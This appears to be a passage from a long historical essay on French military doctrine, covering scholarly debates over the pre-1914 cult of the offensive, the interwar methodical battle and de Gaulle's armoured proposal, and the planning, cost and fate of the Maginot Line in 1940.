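The generals probably knew of this evidence. Every great power sent observers, HistoryNet notes, and staff officers studied their reports in detail. Many concluded that attacks on entrenched positions caused terrible losses but could still succeed if the infantry kept going. Krebs (2012), in *World War Zero?*, a review of recent scholarship, finds this conclusion among influential strategists in almost every country, above all in Germany and France. They held that a mass infantry attack pressed regardless of losses was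 the key to success, and even praised the bayonet as a decisive weapon in trench fighting. Krebs thinks they were probably wrong and gave too little attention to what defenders had done with machine guns and modern artillery.

If the armies of 1914 read the evidence that way, they were following the latest war, which is nearly the opposite of what they are usually accused of. In Manchuria, the Japanese had attacked trenches and beaten the Russians, who mostly defended. An officer in 1906 who said the war had proved attack impossible would have had to explain why the Japanese won.

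The result, however, poorly reflected the fighting. The big infantry assault on Port Arthur in August failed, and the fortress fell only after four more months of digging, mining and heavy shelling. An army that wanted to copy the Japanese should have invested in howitzers and spades as well as training men to charge, though an artillery officer could reply that siege warfare had little to do with battle in open country. The Russians also attacked. Their offensive at the Shahe river in October 1904, as Weapons and Warfare describes, surprised the Japanese but failed to drive them back, and it cost the Russians more than 41,000 men. That failure should have counted against attacking, just as Port Arthur counted in its favour.

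Krebs also points out that neither side could destroy the other. After nineteen months both were exhausted and made a compromise peace. Whatever its tactical lessons, the fighting in Manchuria offered little support to anyone who expected one great battle to settle a war.

The Balkan Wars of 1912–13 came too late to do much more than confirm existing views. In October 1912 the Bulgarians attacked the Ottoman army in Thrace and beat it twice within two weeks. In November they attacked the fortified Çatalca lines outside Constantinople and lost more than 10,000 men in two days without breaking through, but cholera in their ranks made the failure easy to explain away. They stormed the fortress of Adrianople the following March. French officers were pleased that Bulgaria's French-made field guns had outclassed the Ottomans' German ones, which made it harder for those asking for howitzers to argue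 their case.

### Van Evera's Europe-wide myth

Van Evera collects statements in praise of attack from nearly every army. The British General W. G. Knox wrote that the defensive was never an acceptable role to the Briton, and General Haking wrote that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Some Belgian officers wanted their small army to attack so that other countries would not ignore it. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular writer, argued that larger armies favoured the attacker because large defensive movements take longer, but attackers had to move large armies too.

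From recent theory in international relations Van Evera derives five dangers that arise when attack is strong, and he argues that they also arise when people merely believe that it is:

1. States pursue more aggressive foreign policies, because conquest looks cheap and security looks scarce.
2. The side that mobilises or strikes first gains more, so each side is tempted to move before the other.
3. Small shifts in the balance of forces seem to matter more, which makes it tempting to start a war now rather than face a stronger enemy later.
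4. Diplomats take bigger risks and confront their opponents with accomplished facts.
5. Governments keep their military and political plans more secret.

His evidence for the second danger includes Joffre's warning to the French cabinet, during the crisis of July 1914, that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. But Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive*, denies that any army thought a two-day lead would win the war. Armies unloaded their troops well behind the frontier so that a surprise attack could not catch them, and they did not all rush to mobilise after Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia. The two claims are compatible, because Joffre could fear losing a strip of Lorraine without fearing that he would lose the war. Only the fear of losing the war would give a government a strong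 reason to strike first.

Most of the five dangers concern how the war began, but secrecy relates more directly to how armies prepared, because officers cannot criticise a plan they have never seen. Lanrezac's unanswered letter to Joffre is a small example.

The myth has two weaknesses as an explanation of doctrine. First, much of the evidence consists of public statements by people whose job was to encourage soldiers or sell books, and some of them had subtler views. Van Evera himself records in a footnote that Bernhardi thought the defence stronger "as a form of fighting" and the attack superior only in the conduct of a war as a whole. That view is debatable, but it is compatible with understanding firepower. Second, calling the belief a cult doesn't explain where it came from. In a later article, Van Evera concedes that the roots of such illusions "are obscure."

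### Soldiers and politicians

Snyder, also an American political scientist, traces the preference for attack to the interests of armies. A general staff that moves first can follow its own timetable and improvise less, and the promise of a short, victorious war raises the army's standing and leaves less for diplomats to do. Armies always have these interests, so to explain when they prevail, Snyder points to breakdowns in relations between soldiers and civilians.

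In France, the army and many republicans disagreed about conscription. Officers wanted long service, which gave them disciplined, professional troops, while many republicans distrusted the army and wanted a shorter term with more use of reservists. Both sides agreed that briefly trained men were fit mainly for defence, so officers who wanted to keep long service had good reason to insist that the next war would require attacks. Relations collapsed over the Dreyfus affair, in which the army convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence and then resisted efforts to clear him. Governments afterwards promoted generals for their politics and cut service from three years to two. In 1911 Joffre and other senior officers used the ideas of Grandmaison's circle against Michel, and in 1913 they regained the third year of service.

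Unlike a general mood, this account explains the timing, since France had planned a more moderate counter-offensive until 1911. It also explains why the army's council was so hostile to Michel's plan, which would have put reservists into the front line and so undermined the case for long service. Comparing periods within France also provides better evidence than a collection of quotations. In the 1880s and 1890s, when civilian ministers got on well with the army, French plans had mixed defence and attack.

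But in 1911 France also faced a crisis with Germany over Morocco and received Russia's promise to attack early, so the quarrel over conscription was not the only pressure towards the offensive. Other countries are a harder test of the civil-military explanation. In Germany, Snyder says, civilians had almost no say in military planning, and in Russia two groups of generals each wanted a different offensive and nobody had the authority to choose, so the army prepared both with too few troops for either. These are plausibly breakdowns in civil-military relations too, though of very different kinds. Britain had a small professional army, no conscription to argue over and fairly secure civilian control, yet its officers praised the attack almost as strongly as the French did. Snyder notes that armies copy doctrines from armies they respect, which may account for the British. If so, imitation explains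 much of the British case, and civil-military relations explain less.

### Crossing ground under fire

Other historians think the officers had a better argument than either theory allows. An army that wants to take back a province or help an ally has to attack eventually, and its men must then cross several hundred metres of open ground under fire. Howard (1984), in *Men against Fire*, and Echevarria (2002), in *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited*, treat the emphasis on morale as an answer to that problem. Echevarria says the central argument was that soldiers needed enough spirit to make use of the new weapons, especially after what the Russo-Japanese War had shown, and never that spirit alone could overcome firepower.

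A small calculation, using the made-up rates below, shows why this was sensible. Suppose 1,000 men have to cross 800 metres, which takes eight minutes, and men lying down are hit half as often as men on their feet. The men either keep going or stop halfway, lie down for thirty minutes and then finish the advance.

| | Lighter fire | Heavier fire |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men hit per minute, moving | 2% | 10% |
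| Share of men hit per minute, lying down | 1% | 5% |
| Men who arrive without stopping | 851 | 430 |
| Men who arrive after a thirty-minute halt | 629 | 92 |

Attackers who keep moving arrive with about a third more men than those who do not under lighter fire, and more than four times as many under heavier fire. Willingness to keep advancing therefore matters more as weapons improve, so an officer who responded to the machine gun by strengthening his soldiers' determination was addressing a real need.

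The same table also shows the limit of the argument, because even the determined attackers lose more than half their number under heavy fire. They would do better if artillery kept the defenders' heads down, which corresponds to moving from the right-hand column to the left. Echevarria's defence therefore works best for officers who wanted morale and firepower together, such as Foch and Pétain on the more favourable accounts, and much less well for the French artillery rules of 1910, under which the guns opened fire only as the infantry attacked. Howard and Echevarria show that the offensive spirit had sound reasons behind it, but not that the French regulations followed from those reasons.

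Van Evera's quotations suggest that part of the argument was lost as it passed down the ranks. He cites a British officer who held that moral attributes were the primary causes of all great success, which a busy captain could easily take to mean that they were enough.

### Questions the planners could not solve

Kiesling asks how intelligent officers lived with a gap between the army they had and the army they would need. Part of the explanation is what she calls the "tyranny of the mundane". Soldiers spend their days on inspections, timetables and the wishes of their immediate superior, and have little attention left for a war that may never come. Plan XVII took many months of detailed staff work, in which officers could finish a railway timetable but could not settle whether France could hold the Belgian frontier.

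She also relies on cognitive dissonance, by which she means accepting two contrary ideas at once. For example, an officer can believe that defence is the stronger form of war except when his own troops are attacking. In her view, an offensive plan lets a staff concentrate on its own movements and think less about the enemy's, and she suggests that this is partly why Joffre preferred to attack. Intelligence about a deep German advance through Belgium was unwelcome as well as uncertain, because he had no good answer to it.

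Kiesling admits that such a motive does not appear in the records, since commanders do not confess to it. That makes the claim hard to test, and some evidence counts against it. Joffre's request to enter Belgium and his campaign for howitzers show that he could face unpleasant facts. Kiesling's account is more convincing as a description of his silence after he had failed to change those facts. She says that what is extraordinary about French writers' work is "not the wrong answers but the unasked questions," and finds the length of the war among the subjects they hardly discussed.

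### Did German leaders expect a long war?

All these explanations assume that the armies of 1914 misjudged the war they were starting. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues instead that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

Much of Lieber's evidence comes from the German historian Stig Förster. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870–71, came to think another such quick victory extremely unlikely, because other countries now had railways as good as Germany's. Schlieffen and the younger Moltke, who was chief of staff in 1914, shared many of his worries. Internal documents show that senior staff officers expected huge battles of attrition if the first campaign failed. Germany also decided not to invade the Netherlands, because a neutral neighbour would keep German overseas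 trade open, which would matter only in a long war. Lieber also draws on Terence Zuber, who claimed in 1999 that the Schlieffen Plan was an argument for a bigger army and never a real plan of operations, since it used units that did not exist. Critics reply that Zuber goes too far, and that many of the plan's aims survived in later plans.

Snyder and Lieber (2008) debated the article in the same journal the following year. Kiesling describes a milder reading by Holger Herwig, in which Moltke's staff knew that a general European war could not be short but hoped to win the opening battle and so enter the long war, or negotiations, in a better position. She goes further, suggesting that the same men could expect a short war and a long one at the same time. War on the Rocks' *The Great War* maintains that both sides planned for short, decisive campaigns. H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) reports Marc Trachtenberg's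 argument that French and Russian leaders also thought in terms of fighting sooner rather than later, which makes it harder to single out Germany.

Germany's preparations also suggest that it did not confidently expect a long war. It set up an office to manage raw materials only after the fighting had begun, and by the autumn of 1914 its guns were running short of shells. A government that expected years of attrition would surely have stockpiled more. Herwig's reading, with or without Kiesling's addition, seems to fit Germany's actions better.

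Lieber considerably weakens the idea that everyone expected the war to be over by Christmas. He does less to weaken the claim that armies believed in attack, because an army could expect a long war and still favour the offensive. By his account, the opening offensive was meant to seize as much ground as possible before the attrition began. His evidence is also German, so it has little bearing on the French, whose leading writers did argue that the war would be short.

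### Misreading the latest war

The French mostly did not ignore newer evidence. They rewrote their infantry regulations after the Boer War and sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War in Manchuria. They later discounted the evidence from the Boer War, but the fighting in Manchuria gave them a respectable reason to do so.

Armies misread the war in Manchuria. They credited the Japanese infantry with a success that owed at least as much to howitzers and digging, and they seem to have given little weight to the Russian attack that failed. This fits Murray's remark that armies study what makes them comfortable, because the lesson they preferred was one that a French officer already believed about 1870 and could use in an argument about conscription. It was also easier to act on, since determination did not require a vote in parliament or the consent of the artillery branch.

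The expectation that a war would be decided quickly, carried over from 1870, comes closest to preparing for the previous war. The Russo-Japanese War, which lasted nineteen months, had already given reason to doubt it. Other parts of the doctrine were well reasoned. France had to attack early if it wanted Russia to do the same, and troops who stop under fire do suffer more casualties.

The decision to send infantry forward without a bombardment can be criticised without hindsight. By 1905 the observers had seen the infantry assault on Port Arthur fail in August 1904, and they had seen what happened after the howitzers arrived.

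## The methodical battle: French doctrine between the wars

By 1918 French commanders had stopped sending infantry forward without a bombardment, and the army based its doctrine between the wars on that lesson. It had also corrected itself after its defeat in 1870, which it blamed on passive generals, by teaching their successors to attack. This time it had won, so its officers had better grounds for thinking they had found the right method and less reason to look for another.

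### Lessons from the Western Front

Marshal Philippe Pétain, who took command of the French army in 1917, summed up the main lesson in a maxim that Ng quotes in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"*: attack is fire that advances, defence is fire that stops, and "the cannon conquers, the infantry occupies."

Two attacks in 1917 on the same ridge north-east of Paris strengthened Pétain's case for limited, carefully prepared offensives. In April General Robert Nivelle tried to break through the whole German position on the Chemin des Dames within a day or two. He lost well over 100,000 men in ten days, and much of the army mutinied. In October, at La Malmaison on the western end of the ridge, Pétain's guns fired for six days. The infantry then advanced up to six kilometres to lines chosen beforehand and stopped. The French lost about 12,000 men and took roughly as many prisoners.

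The First World War killed 1.3 million Frenchmen, including, according to HistoryNet, 27 per cent of men aged 18 to 27. After such losses, any method that spared the infantry was bound to appeal to France, whatever its other merits.

According to *A Policy of Defeat* (Campbell and McIntyre, 2018), the French army never made a comprehensive study of 1914–18 and concentrated on a few battles it had won in 1918. By the second half of that year the German army was running out of men, so pausing an attack and giving the enemy time to recover did the French less harm than it would have against a fresh opponent. An officer who read only about those battles could easily have overrated the method.

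French leaders also concluded that another war with Germany would be long and that France could not win it alone. They planned to hold the first German attack as far forward as possible, let the Germans wear themselves out, and build up men and equipment with their allies before going on the offensive. Foch had argued before 1914 that a mass army could not stay in the field for long, but the four years of war that followed gave French leaders good reason to reject that view.

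### A battle in steps

The French called their method *bataille conduite*, usually translated as "methodical battle". An attack went roughly as follows:

1. The staff assembled the artillery, most of it under corps or army command. Gunners stockpiled shells, laid telephone lines and worked out a timetable of targets.
2. After a bombardment, infantry and tanks advanced behind a moving curtain of shellfire to a line marked on the map.
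3. They halted there, while the guns could still protect them against a counter-attack.
4. The guns moved forward, with their ammunition and telephone wire, and the staff prepared a new timetable.
5. The next advance began.

Roncolato (1996), in *Methodical Battle Didn't Work Then Won't Work Now*, says that moving the guns sometimes took up to twelve hours. That figure is best taken as the slow end of the range, because Roncolato, an American naval officer, was criticising centralised control in his own country's forces and had no reason to flatter the French system.

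A calculation shows how much depended on this halt. Suppose the guns stand 3 kilometres behind the starting line and can fire accurately out to 8, so that the infantry can go 5 kilometres before it outruns them. The shellfire moves forward 100 metres every four minutes. (Apart from the twelve hours, the numbers are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out darkness and the bombardment before each advance.)

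| | Advance | Halt | Full cycle | Average distance in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry pace, slow guns | 3 h 20 min | 12 h | 15 h 20 min | 7.8 km |
| Twice the infantry pace, slow guns | 1 h 40 min | 12 h | 13 h 40 min | 8.8 km |
| Infantry pace, guns moved in 4 hours | 3 h 20 min | 4 h | 7 h 20 min | 16.4 km |

Doubling the speed of the advance gains only about 12 per cent, because the attackers spend most of the day waiting. History of War's *The Seeds of Disaster*, a review of Doughty's book on interwar doctrine, mentions that French critics faulted some tanks for being too fast, since they had only to keep up with the infantry. Within the method, the critics were nearly right. Their reasoning fails only if tanks can sometimes advance without waiting for the guns.

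In the table, moving the guns in a third of the time more than doubles the rate of advance, which suggests that an army that believed in this method should have made buying tractors and lorries for its artillery a high priority. Yet Campbell and McIntyre report that by 1939 the army had motorised only 44 of its more than 200 artillery regiments. Horses pulled the rest. Even someone who accepts the whole doctrine can criticise the army for this.

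### Control from above

Central control was necessary because one group of batteries might be firing for several battalions at once, on a timetable that all of them had to keep. A battalion that hurried through a gap in the German line would run into French shells or move out of range of French support. Only a senior headquarters could make the advance safe, by changing the targets of every battery involved and telling all the neighbouring units, and this took time. According to HistoryNet, the army recognised that the system left little room for initiative but thought its junior commanders and their men too poorly trained to be trusted with more.

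Headquarters sent these orders mainly by field telephone and courier. Telephones suited a battle with long halts, because signallers could lay wire while the guns moved up. The army therefore saw little need for anything more flexible, and according to Campbell and McIntyre it spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. But an army with almost no radios cannot easily fight faster, even if its commanders change their minds.

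On the defensive, the French expected to break up an attack with artillery fire, seal off any ground the enemy had taken, and then destroy him with a massive, methodically prepared counter-attack. Slowness mattered most here, because the enemy might have moved on during the twelve hours it could take to organise the counter-attack, whereas a halt of the same length while attacking meant a lost opportunity.

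Roncolato says the French assumed the Germans would behave as they had at Verdun in 1916 and that the pace of battle had hardly changed since. This is the most plausible sense in which the army was preparing for the previous war. Heavy guns and careful planning were useful in any war between large armies, but the doctrine also depended on the enemy moving slowly enough for French staffs to finish their plans before the situation changed.

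### The instructions of 1921 and 1936

A commission under Pétain drafted the basic text, an October 1921 instruction on handling large units (Ministère de la guerre, *Instruction provisoire du 6 octobre 1921 sur l'emploi tactique des grandes unités*, 1930 printing). It made artillery fire the main means of both attack and defence, and treated tanks as a way to help the infantry advance. Although officially provisional, the instruction stayed in force for fifteen years, and Doughty reports in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* that the army nicknamed it its gospel.

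General Jean-Baptiste Estienne, the artilleryman who had created the French tank force during the war, thought this far too narrow. According to Theatrum Belli's *La problématique des chars en France 1920-1939*, he argued that tanks would be fully effective only if used in large numbers, and that some should be heavy, with a gun able to fire directly at targets about 1,000 metres away. Officers in the general staff and the staff college who believed in a continuous front opposed him. In 1922 he proposed an early form of armoured division, but the high command instead abolished the separate tank headquarters and put tanks under the infantry.

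The instruction of August 1936 made more allowance for new equipment. It discussed large motorised units, whose infantry rode in lorries, and the cavalry's new light mechanised divisions, which combined tanks with motorised infantry. It also took account of aircraft and anti-tank guns. The instruction accepted that all this permitted "a certain acceleration of the rhythm of battle", in Campbell and McIntyre's summary, but it did not treat a faster rhythm as requiring a different approach to command.

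The instruction of 1936 took account of the new weapons and estimated their effect, but it assumed the same battle would run somewhat faster. It allowed for each step taking eight hours rather than twelve, which a headquarters could manage by working harder. It largely left out the possibility that German tanks would keep going without a halt, in which case extra work on the old timetable would not help.

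Officers who disagreed with the doctrine also found it harder to say so than before 1914, when they could at least argue in print. In 1935 General Maurice Gamelin, by then the army's most senior officer, made the high command the sole judge of doctrine, and serving officers needed its approval for every article, lecture and book.

### Too few men and too little training

In the early 1930s France had about 42 million people and Germany more than 65 million. French births had also fallen during the First World War, because men were away at the front or had died there. The boys born between 1915 and 1919 reached military age in the late 1930s, and Ng says these yearly classes of recruits were almost half the normal size. By 1935 France was also keeping about 40 per cent of its army overseas.

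Parliament cut conscript service from three years to two in 1921, to eighteen months in 1923 and to one year in 1928, and did not restore the second year until 1935. The high command had asked for 150,000 career soldiers, but a 1928 law set a ceiling of 106,000, which the army never reached. Those regulars had to man the frontier, staff the headquarters and train 220,000 to 230,000 conscripts a year. Half of them arrived every six months, so many of the men in uniform at any time were still learning the basics.

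France's peacetime army was mostly a training school, and it could fight a major war only after calling up reservists. Even an "active" infantry regiment would fill up with them. According to HistoryNet, regulars would make up only about a third of its officers, and Ng's figures imply nearer a quarter. Men who had served for one year, some time ago, would serve under officers they had never met. Such a unit could follow a timetable and advance to a line on the map, but it probably couldn't pursue an enemy through a gap at a lieutenant's discretion.

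This system also left the government with very few options between doing nothing and calling up the nation. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France had no substantial force ready to march in at once, and the government limited itself to protests and precautions. A country that can act only by starting a general mobilisation will usually hesitate, though German strength and British reluctance also influenced the French response.

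Money limited the army less than one might expect. According to HistoryNet, France spent a larger share of its national income on defence between 1919 and 1935 than any other European country. But Ng points out that most of the army's budget went on pay and upkeep, and that until 1936 only the fortifications received steady multi-year funding. The large orders for modern weapons began with a 14-billion-franc programme in 1936.

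France could not make up the difference in population by itself. The promise of British and American protection had lapsed soon after the peace settlement, and Ng says French policymakers expected to lose another total war if they fought Germany alone. They needed British money, shipping and industry, and a naval blockade that would take months or years to work. They also had to avoid looking like the aggressor, because Britain was unlikely to back a French attack on Germany. Waiting therefore served a diplomatic purpose as well as a military one.

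### De Gaulle's alternative

In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known lieutenant colonel, published *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards the Professional Army"). He wanted 100,000 volunteers in six armoured divisions, each with a brigade of tanks, one of infantry and one of artillery. A light armoured division would scout for them, and a brigade of heavy tanks would attack fortifications. Weapons and Warfare compares the plan to Liddell Hart's somewhat similar proposal for the British army.

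De Gaulle gave three reasons for creating a standing armoured force. First, an enemy who broke through in Flanders, the Ardennes, Lorraine or Alsace could head straight for Paris before France had finished mobilising. Second, France needed a force it could use in a lesser crisis, because no government would call up the nation except in extreme danger. Third, he thought modern machines demanded skills that a conscript could not learn in a year. The Rhineland crisis two years later supported his second argument, because the government had no such force.

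The left rejected the proposal mainly on political grounds. Many French republicans believed in the "nation in arms", the principle that citizens should defend the country, and they distrusted professional soldiers. Doughty explains that a professional army had lost the war of 1870–71 and the nation in arms had won the First World War. Republicans also feared that professionals might obey a general against the republic, or tempt a government into starting a war. De Gaulle added to the last fear by writing that France might sometimes want to seize a prize quickly and present its opponent with an accomplished fact. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, called the proposal a "menace to peace".

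Soldiers also objected to de Gaulle's force, which would have needed almost as many men as the 106,000 regulars the law allowed. Those regulars were already training the rest of the army, so either the mass army would have lost its instructors or parliament would have had to pay for a second professional army. Some generals preferred to buy anti-tank guns, because they cost less than tanks and conscripts could learn to use them. According to HistoryNet, Gamelin wanted armoured divisions but objected to tying them to a separate professional corps, which was certain to provoke the left.

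Gamelin was right about the politics. Doughty concludes that France rejected a professional armoured force without properly considering what large tank formations could do, because the argument over professional soldiers had overshadowed the argument over tanks. General André Doumenc, Estienne's former chief of staff, had called for large armoured units in 1927 without demanding a professional army to man them, but his proposal attracted much less attention.

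The army still built thousands of tanks, and by May 1940 it had three armoured divisions and three light mechanised ones. But it authorised the first two armoured divisions only in 1939, and according to Campbell and McIntyre each was to have only four weak tank battalions. Even these divisions had to fit their attacks into the methodical battle. De Gaulle's professional force of 100,000 might have avoided this, since he saw speed as its main advantage, but it would still have had to rely on the mass army to hold the rest of the front.

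### Why the army chose this doctrine

When Doughty began his research in 1971, common explanations of the French collapse included conspiracy, destiny and divine disfavour, according to *Illuminating Strange Defeat and Pyrrhic Victory*, an article on his career. His work drew attention to doctrine instead. In 1974 he wrote that French commanders had learned the lessons of the First World War too well and could picture only a similar war. In his later book, *The seeds of disaster*, he judges them less harshly. He denies that the army tried to fight in 1940 just as it had in 1918, describes serious experiments with tanks, infantry and guns working together, and calls the resulting doctrine logical. The two judgements are compatible, because an army can replace much of its equipment while keeping an old assumption about how fast battles move.

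In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, the American political scientist Barry Posen compares two general theories of doctrine, one based on the habits and interests of military organisations and the other on the balance of power between states. He finds the second more useful for explaining French, British and German doctrine. A country that is weaker than its enemy and needs allies has good reason to stay on the defensive until those allies arrive, which describes French strategy well.

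It describes French tactics less well, because weakness doesn't lead to any particular way of fighting. In the 1920s the German army was far weaker than the French, and it tried to compensate with speed and initiative. The armies differed partly because they had different kinds of soldiers. The Treaty of Versailles had banned conscription in Germany and limited its army to 100,000 long-service professionals. De Gaulle later sought a similar professional force for France but failed to get it.

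In *Imagining war*, Elizabeth Kier, another political scientist, argues that civilians set the terms of conscription, but an army's culture determines how it responds. French officers could not imagine short-service conscripts attacking, so when parliament cut service to one year in 1928, they concluded that the army had to defend. Her view that armies do not always prefer the offensive challenges theories like Snyder's. The French record fits her claim both in 1913, when the army adopted its most aggressive regulations just as it regained the third year of service, and after 1928, when it became more defensive.

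Kier's argument fits the dates poorly as an explanation of how the army fought. The methodical battle was already in the instruction of 1921, when conscripts still served for two years, so the 1928 law introducing one-year service cannot have produced it. The army also kept the method when two-year service returned in 1935, although by then its reserves were full of men who had served only one. Her argument better explains why the army expected to stay on the defensive for so long at the start of a war.

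Kiesling's *Arming Against Hitler* (1996) argues that the officers had less choice than Kier claims, and that the doctrine was a reasonable fit to limits the army could not remove. Its reservists were poorly trained and could manage only a slow, tightly controlled battle. Evidence from 1918 gives some support to both scholars. By then French conscripts were going to the front after no more than three months' training, and they attacked successfully for months. This supports Kier's argument that short-service men could attack, but they did so behind massed artillery and under close control, as Kiesling would expect. Her explanation is incomplete, since relying on conscripts did not force the army to spend so little on radios or to keep its artillery horse-drawn.

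Douglas Porch, a historian of the French army, doubts that doctrine was the main problem. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (2000), his review of Kier's book, he rejects her claim that their doctrines led France and Britain to defeat, and argues that the two countries failed to carry them out effectively. In *France in the Age of Total War* (2022), he adds that political divisions and rivalry between and within the armed services made it hard to agree on a coherent plan of defence.

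The later course of the war partly supports Porch. History of War's reviewer notes that the Allies in Normandy in 1944 also attacked behind carefully planned bombardments and kept tanks and infantry together, and they won. The reviewer blames the methodical battle less than the French command structure, which could not respond quickly when the situation changed. But the Allies of 1944 had plenty of radios and motor transport, controlled the air and usually chose when to attack, so being methodical was less risky for them.

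Porch's argument also requires a clear separation between doctrine and execution, which is hard to make. A general who ignores a sound regulation is at fault, but French regulations required commanders to wait for artillery and for orders from above, and the army had bought telephones and horses suited to this way of fighting. A headquarters that reacted too slowly may have been badly run, but it may also have been following procedures it had practised for twenty years.

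## The Maginot Line and the defeat of May 1940

Few people outside the army had heard of the methodical battle, but the Maginot Line was famous throughout France, and many blamed it for the defeat. Vinen, reviewing a recent history of the Line, recalls that after 1945 de Gaulle's followers treated it as a symbol of everything that had been wrong with France. But the Germans broke through at Sedan, on the river Meuse, beyond the last of the forts. A fair judgment of the Line depends on what its builders wanted from it and what the rest of the French army was supposed to do.

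### What the builders wanted

Until 1930 French troops occupied the Rhineland, and France could threaten to seize German territory if Germany broke the peace treaty. Guichard (2000), in *La place des systèmes de fortifications modernes dans la stratégie française*, a paper for the French staff college, quotes General Charles Mangin asking where the army was meant to build forts while it stood on the Rhine: surely not behind itself? Once the troops came home, France needed some other protection. The Line had five main purposes:

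- to stop a surprise attack by an army that had not yet announced its intentions;
- to cover mobilisation, which took two to three weeks;
- to protect the mines and steelworks of Lorraine, which lay so near the frontier that the army could not retreat to gain time, as it had in 1914;
- to save men, because concrete and machine guns could hold a front with fewer soldiers;
- to make a direct attack so unattractive that the Germans would come through Belgium, where France hoped to fight beside allies and off its own soil.

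Accounts differ on how long the forts had to hold. The usual figure is three weeks, the time needed for mobilisation. But Guichard quotes Colonel Jean Fabry telling parliament that the forts were not meant to withstand sieges, and that the covering troops needed them "for a few days". The two accounts are roughly compatible, since field divisions would arrive to help the forts well before the whole army was ready.

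The forts did not have to be impregnable to serve these purposes, and senior soldiers warned against relying on them alone. In 1926 Marshal Joffre's commission on the defence of the territory advised its successors that a fortified position could only parry a sudden attack, and that no strategy should rest on fortification alone. That December, Pétain told the army's highest council that the forts would cost 5 billion francs when the army needed 6 billion for weapons. He feared that they would give the nation a false idea of its security. He did not oppose fortification itself, and the following October the council adopted a design he favoured.

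Newspapers later described the Maginot Line as an impassable barrier, and many French people believed them. This publicity created a false sense of security and contradicted the advice of the men who had planned the Line.

### From the frontier to the forts

The Line was a zone up to 25 kilometres deep. Invaders would first meet fortified houses near the border, where small garrisons would raise the alarm, blow up bridges and block roads. Next came concrete outposts, which would delay them while the main crews took their places. The main position began about 10 kilometres from the frontier, behind six rows of upright steel rails to stop tanks and a belt of barbed wire to stop infantry.

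Two kinds of fortification stood behind the wire. Casemates were concrete bunkers for 20 to 30 men with machine guns and anti-tank guns. *Ouvrages* were underground forts with several fighting blocks on the surface. The small ones had 100 to 200 men and mostly infantry weapons. The large ones also had artillery, and each could fire on its neighbours to clear attackers off their roofs. Ordinary infantry divisions with their own guns had to hold the ground between the forts.

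According to Passmore's *What Was The Maginot Line?*, the largest artillery fort, Hackenberg, covered the most direct route from Germany to Paris. It had seventeen fighting blocks and about 1,000 men. Four blocks had rapid-firing 75 mm guns with a range of up to 12 kilometres, and two had 135 mm howitzers. Trains entered through the munitions entrance at the rear and ran under the hill past a power station, kitchens, an infirmary and sleeping quarters. The line was 96 metres below the surface at its deepest point, and lifts and stairs led up to the guns.

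The engineers put about 95 per cent of a fort like this underground, according to *La ligne Maginot*, a guide from the Musée du Génie, the French army engineers' museum. The crew could live there for three months without resupply. If there was a threat of gas, they sealed the doors and pumped in filtered air so that the pressure inside kept the gas out. Each 75 mm gun had 4,000 shells and could fire 30 a minute, so at full speed its stock would last a little over two hours. Passmore reports that the damp, cold and artificial light produced a state of mind that the men called *bétonite*, or "concretitis".

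### How much it cost

Figures for the cost of the Maginot Line conflict mainly because they refer to different stages of the work. Parliament voted 2,900 million francs in January 1930, and Chemins de mémoire's *André Maginot* says that extra costs raised the total to 3,442 million within the year. That probably explains the common figure of about 3 billion. At the exchange rate of the time, about 25 francs to the dollar, 3 billion francs was about 120 million dollars, not the 3.9 billion dollars sometimes given. After 1930 the government fortified more of the frontier and strengthened existing defences. EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built* reports that the cost had doubled by 1940, which would make it about 5.8 billion francs, and the Musée du Génie puts the total at more than 5 billion. The safest short answer is "between 5 and 6 billion francs", because the museum is the most specialised of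 these sources and its figure agrees reasonably well with EBSCO's.

Conversions into modern money are less reliable. Passmore converts Hackenberg's cost of 170 million francs, excluding weapons, into 135 million euros. At that rate, 5 billion francs would be about 4 billion euros, but Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line* gives more than 7 billion. The larger figure may include weapons and other works, or use a different conversion.

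Pétain had warned that the forts would compete with the army's weapons for money. The rearmament programme of 1936 was more than twice as large in francs as spending on the Line, but the franc was losing value, so the real difference was smaller. According to the Musée du Génie, events proved the critics right because modernisation started too late. But France and its allies had more tanks than Germany in May 1940. France lacked radios, modern aircraft and experienced armoured divisions, and nobody can show that parliament would have spent the money on these in 1930 if it had refused to fund the forts.

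### The Line under attack

La Ferté, a small work at the far western end of the Line, was the first fort to fall. It belonged to a later and cheaper extension, and Passmore calls it the weakest link even there. It had machine guns and anti-tank guns but no artillery. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, German troops attacked it on 15 May 1940, after the crossing at Sedan had left it exposed. Heavy guns shelled the fort, and engineers then climbed onto the blocks and used explosives against the armoured cupolas. By 19 May the whole garrison was dead, 106 men by Passmore's count and 107 by another. Most of them had probably suffocated underground.

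La Ferté's position was so poor because it lay at the end of the chain, with little artillery in range. Guichard writes of fortification in general that an attacker can quickly neutralise a strongpoint that its neighbours cannot support.

The main German attacks on the Maginot Line came in June, when the campaign was already lost and the French high command was pulling the field divisions south. On 14 June the German First Army attacked near Saarbrücken, where the French relied on flooded ground and light bunkers, and broke through as the defenders withdrew. It then took four small forts from the flanks and rear. The next day the Seventh Army crossed the Rhine, which the French had defended only with casemates, and then took Colmar and Strasbourg. Another attack broke through a weak sector in the Vosges mountains.

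The large forts did much better. Dive-bombers repeatedly attacked Schoenenbourg, in Alsace, but its guns kept working. The defenders stopped a German attack near Wissembourg. When the armistice came, most of the large forts were intact and several commanders wanted to fight on. General Maxime Weygand, who had replaced Gamelin, ordered the crews out, and they became prisoners.

Before the armistice, the Germans took La Ferté by force and, in June, four small forts, but none of the big artillery forts facing Germany. The Musée du Génie is therefore wrong to claim that they took none of the Line's forts by force. The June losses are an imperfect test of the design, because its builders had relied on infantry divisions between the forts, and those divisions had gone.

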